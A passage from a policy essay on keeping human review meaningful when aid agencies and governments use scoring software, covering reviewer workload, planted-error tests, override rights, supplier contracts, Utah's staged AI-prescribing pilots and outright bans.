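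The agency could instead reserve grants for the slow queue. That queue holds 270 of the 750 qualifying families, so its proportional share would be 216 of the 600 grants. The software could then approve no more than 384 families at first. To set that share, the agency would need staff to assess a sample of the slow queue before it spent most of the money. Some families in the fast queue would have to wait, and the agency would have to refuse some of them.

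## What can stop the drift

Canada lets software approve visa applications but not refuse them. This rule prevents full automation, because officers will still make every refusal even if the department extends the software to more programmes. Agencies could adopt several other limits, but each mainly addresses one part of the drift. A legal right to override a score, for example, doesn't help a family whose caseworker has no time to open the file.

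### Keeping reviewers alert

Reviewers with too many files tend to accept the tool's recommendations, so an agency can start by guaranteeing them enough time for each file. At 15 minutes a file, ten caseworkers who each have seven hours a day for reviews can handle 280 files a day. If the tool recommends removing 400 families from aid that day, 120 have to wait, and the guarantee helps those families only if they keep their aid in the meantime. Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the tool, as Australia's home-care assessors found.

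The order of work matters too. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. An aid office could have caseworkers enter "keep" or "remove" before the score appears. The office could then measure how often the score changed someone's mind, which it can't learn from an override rate. Hurried staff might enter anything to get to the score, so this safeguard depends on the first one.

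Planted errors test whether reviewers are still paying attention. Allegheny County's database fault was an accidental test of this kind. An agency that plants errors should decide beforehand what it will do if reviewers miss too many. If staff catch fewer than 35 of 50, for instance, it might halve caseloads or stop using the tool to recommend removals. Without such a rule, managers can record a bad result and change nothing. Reviewers can also improve only so much because, as Green points out, judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one.

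Publishing override rates and the share of appeals that succeed would let outsiders notice a decline, but an agency can improve these figures without improving its decisions. Suppose 1,000 refused families appeal and 300 win. The agency then introduces a longer form, which deters 200 of the families who would have won. Now 100 of 800 appeals succeed, so the share has fallen from 30 to 12.5 percent, but 200 more families go without aid. The agency should also publish how many families it refused, how many appealed, and the results of its planted tests.

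### Protecting the power to disagree

If reviewers have a legal right to substitute their own decision, managers cannot quietly take that power away. Australia's assessors had it only in guidance, which officials could rewrite. The Senate's override bill would put it in law. An aid agency outside national law could put the right in a policy that only its governing board can change, or in its agreements with donors. But the right only keeps review possible and does not ensure that anyone reviews carefully. Polish job-centre clerks had the final say throughout and hardly ever used it.

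An agency could also require fresh approval whenever a tool gains a new use or more authority. In the hypothetical refugee camp where a log of missed meals came to be used to remove families from the ration list, someone would have had to justify that use before it began. New uses are fairly easy to spot, but authority can grow without any change to the software or the rules. The agency therefore needs to define in advance what triggers a new approval, such as caseloads passing a set limit, staff losing access to part of the file, or results taking effect by default. The approving body may still approve every expansion, as EU legislators did with Eurodac.

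An expiry date stops the tool unless someone renews it. This helps because a busy board may never question a tool that causes it no trouble. However, renewal can become a formality unless the agency has to produce new evidence each time. An expiry date is also credible only if the agency could manage without the tool, and by then it may have no alternative. When a judge stopped Arkansas from using its home-care algorithm, the state said it had no way to enrol anyone.

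### Green's two-stage approval

These measures all apply to tools an agency already has. Green proposes intervening earlier, by holding leaders accountable for choosing the tool. He calls this institutional oversight.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report justifying its use of the tool and the role it gives people. It starts with "red lines", uses that would be wrong however accurate the tool was. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far the tool can be trusted. Trust depends on tests of the tool's accuracy and fairness, openness about its code and data, and the harm a mistake would do.

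| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | People decide, with the tool's help only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy tool** | The tool decides most or all cases | People decide, with the tool's help only if rigorous research shows a benefit |

A well-tested search for duplicate registrations belongs at the bottom left, and a decision to end a widow's cash aid because of an unexplained score belongs at the top right. The proxy means test is harder to place. Its errors are a reason for people to decide, but an agency with 50,000 applicants and 12 caseworkers can't assess everyone individually, so the realistic alternative may be another crude rule.

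If an agency plans to have people and software work together, Green wants it to test the combination before adopting it, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will use it. None of the 41 policies in his survey required such a test. The agency would also have to monitor overrides after launch, because people's use of a tool can change.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and a democratic body or the public has to approve it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. The council discusses each proposal at a public meeting and can reject it. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests publishing the proposal, inviting comments and answering them.

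Green's two-stage system would stop the drift at its first step if the human role is only nominal. The evidence for it is indirect, because Green assembled it from existing practices and nobody has run the whole system. Amsterdam's experience supports the first stage, because the city compared its welfare model with caseworkers and then dropped the model. The second stage fits humanitarian aid less well, because refugees usually can't vote, and the people who can may be happy with a system that refuses more refugees. An elected refugee committee could review the report instead, but only if the agency had to accept a rejection.

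### Software that changes after purchase

Prior approval also doesn't help much if the supplier later replaces what the agency approved, but contracts can address this. Coppi's procurement toolkit in *Suggested foundations for a digital service framework in the algorithmic age* describes an imaginary NGO that gives refugees legal help. An update to its data-collection software starts sending information to the supplier's cloud, and the NGO can't remove the new function. It switches suppliers and rewrites its contracts to bar algorithmic systems outside its oversight. The new contracts include penalties, a right to terminate, and remedies for people harmed. The toolkit also recommends clauses on disclosing the use of AI and on liability for its errors.

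Those clauses would clearly cover a supplier that replaced a scripted chatbot with generative AI, as happened with Tessa. It is less clear whether they cover a new version of a model the NGO already uses. In *Humanitarian Procurement Was Built to Buy Trucks, Not AI Software*, Vota (2026) goes further, asking that suppliers announce planned changes to their models, let buyers test a version and stay on it, and warn them before its behaviour changes. Vota cites research in which GPT-4's accuracy on one maths task fell from 84 to 51 percent between March and June 2023. One task can't show that the model got worse overall, but a buyer relying on it for that task would have wanted a warning.

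With advance notice of a new version, an agency could run 500 old files through it. If 30 recommendations change, staff can review those cases before any family is affected.

Small organisations have little power to demand such terms. None of those Coppi consulted had a dedicated procurement process for algorithms, and many thought one would be pointless because the tools change too fast. Vota's organisation, Intelehealth, avoids silent updates by hosting open models itself, which requires money and technical staff that many NGOs don't have.

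### Appeals with full powers

An appeal comes too late to prevent the drift, but it can limit the harm and reveal a bad rule. The officer who hears it needs the power to correct the record, set the score aside and order payment. South Africa's grant appeals lacked this power because the system checked the same bank account again. The officer also needs places to award, either reserved for appeals or given out as they become free.

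Many families won't appeal. The agency could automatically send a random sample of refusals to the appeals officer for a blind second assessment, which would also show how many mistakes ordinary appeals miss.

### Utah's planned reduction

An organisation can reduce human review without drift if it plans the reduction, states what evidence each step requires and publishes the plan, so that people can object before it begins. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which AI prescribes acne creams and gels to adults. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

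The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a staged reduction in the review of AI prescriptions. In the first stage, two doctors must approve each prescription. In the last, monthly checks cover at least 10 percent of prescriptions. To advance, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95 percent of the time and never miss a warning sign that should have made it stop. A severe injury or critical failure returns every case to full review. The AI can choose only from approved treatments, and patients can ask for a doctor at any time.

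The 95 percent condition has a serious weakness. If doctors see the AI's recommendation before they judge the case, complacent doctors will agree with it more often, which will end their review sooner. The plan would then reproduce the slippery slope, with doctors' acceptance as the official reason for removing them. Having doctors decide some cases before they see the recommendation would largely solve this. It would also help to compare how often doctors agree with the AI and how often they agree with each other, as slides from the State of Utah do for an earlier pilot by Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. In that pilot, the two rates were about the same.

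The number of cases also matters, because a system that doctors would agree with 92 percent of the time in the long run still has about an 18 percent chance of reaching 95 percent agreement in its first 100 cases. A third company, Legion Health, faces a harder test for renewing psychiatric medication. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that the company needs more than 98 percent agreement over 250 requests and then 99 percent over the next 1,000.

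Utah has also tightened a plan after launch. Doctronic could originally move to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 in each group of medications. About three months in, doctors were still authorising every request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents by then and no robust evidence of benefits.

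A staged plan for one tool doesn't limit what the state approves next. In April 2026, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* reassured the state's medical board that Doctronic's AI could not start new prescriptions. Six months later, Utah let Nolla's AI do so. The state broke no promise, since the limit applied only to Doctronic, but its programme had gone from renewals to first prescriptions in about a year. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello had warned that people say yes to one use of AI and soon admit far more of it than they had envisioned. Utah approved each expansion openly, so this isn't function creep, but it could still be a slippery slope.

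### Adapting the plan to aid

Aid agencies often lose touch with the families they refuse, so before an agency reduced staff review, it would need to measure the tool's error rate, which it could do by visiting a random sample of refused families. Agreement between staff and the software doesn't measure that rate. If 300 visits found 15 wrong refusals, the true rate of wrong refusals would probably be between 3 and 8 percent. At $20 each, the visits would cost $6,000. The agency would need more visits to check separately on groups that the tool might treat badly, such as households that have recently lost an earner.

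An agency that automates aid decisions would need a condition for reversing the change and enough staff to carry out the reversal. Suppose it promises that caseworkers will review every application again if wrong refusals exceed 5 percent. With 10,000 applications a month and 15 minutes for each, that takes 2,500 hours, or about 18 caseworkers at 140 hours each. If the agency has kept only three caseworkers to check samples, it can't keep the promise. It could train other staff to step in, or suspend refusals until it has hired more people.

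Finally, someone outside the agency should decide whether it may move to the next stage, because the agency saves money by moving. In Utah, companies can't move their own pilots to the next stage. The state's AI office and the relevant regulator must both agree to a pilot, and the office decides whether Doctronic moves on. But the office must foster innovation as well as protect the public, and the doctors on the medical board can only advise. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The state refused the next day because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable answer about the current phase, but the board was worried about renewals without such review. The board has since set up a working group that meets the office regularly, but the board still can't stop a pilot.

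For aid, the deciding body might be a panel that includes independent evaluators and people elected by aid recipients. Donors could pay for it but shouldn't control it, since they also benefit from lower costs.

### The cost of safeguards, and the case for bans

These safeguards cost money that could otherwise go to families. Devex's *These 5 questions will define the future of aid in 2026* cites an estimated 35 percent fall in humanitarian funding over the previous year. Vota, who favours stronger procurement, concedes that an organisation that has just lost half its budget won't set up a department to govern its technology, and that its staff will use a free chatbot instead.

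Safeguards are worth their cost only if they correct enough mistakes. Suppose a programme has $6 million and gives 20,000 families $300 each. Safeguards costing $90,000 mean 300 fewer grants. If they move 600 grants from families who don't qualify to families who do, the programme reaches at least 300 more qualifying families than before. If they move only 100, the money would probably have done more good as aid. An agency can't know which is true until it has measured its errors, so it should visit a modest sample of families before paying for the more expensive safeguards.

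Banning some uses is simpler and cheaper than evaluating them. An agency could forbid software from stopping anyone's aid, or prohibit sharing refugees' registration data with the government they fled. Nobody would have to calculate an agreement rate or decide whether 94 percent is high enough. A ban is also harder to weaken gradually, and organisations that can't afford an evaluator can still follow it. Green would ban unacceptable uses because better accuracy or oversight would only make those unjust systems easier to defend.

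But bans can cover too little or too much. A ban on "AI" wouldn't cover Australia's home-care tool if the department is right that it isn't AI. Nominal review will satisfy a ban that only requires a person to make each refusal. A wider ban on automated decisions would have stopped Togo from paying people quickly during the pandemic. Bans can also be hard to win. Green recounts that 62 civil society organisations asked the EU to set red lines, but the AI Act as first proposed allowed most of the uses they listed and classed them as high-risk.

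It seems better to ban only the gravest harms outright and set conditions for everything else. Handing refugees' data to their persecutors should be banned outright, since no error rate would make it acceptable. Automatic refusals could start under a ban that an outside body may lift for a particular programme once the agency has measured its errors and shown that it can reverse course. Only agencies that want to automate refusals would then have to produce this evidence.

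A small NGO could use a score to approve families quickly or to decide whom to visit first, and leave every removal to a caseworker with the time and power to refuse it. Some families who no longer qualify would keep their aid longer, and with a fixed budget others would have to wait. The NGO would have to decide whether it could accept that delay.
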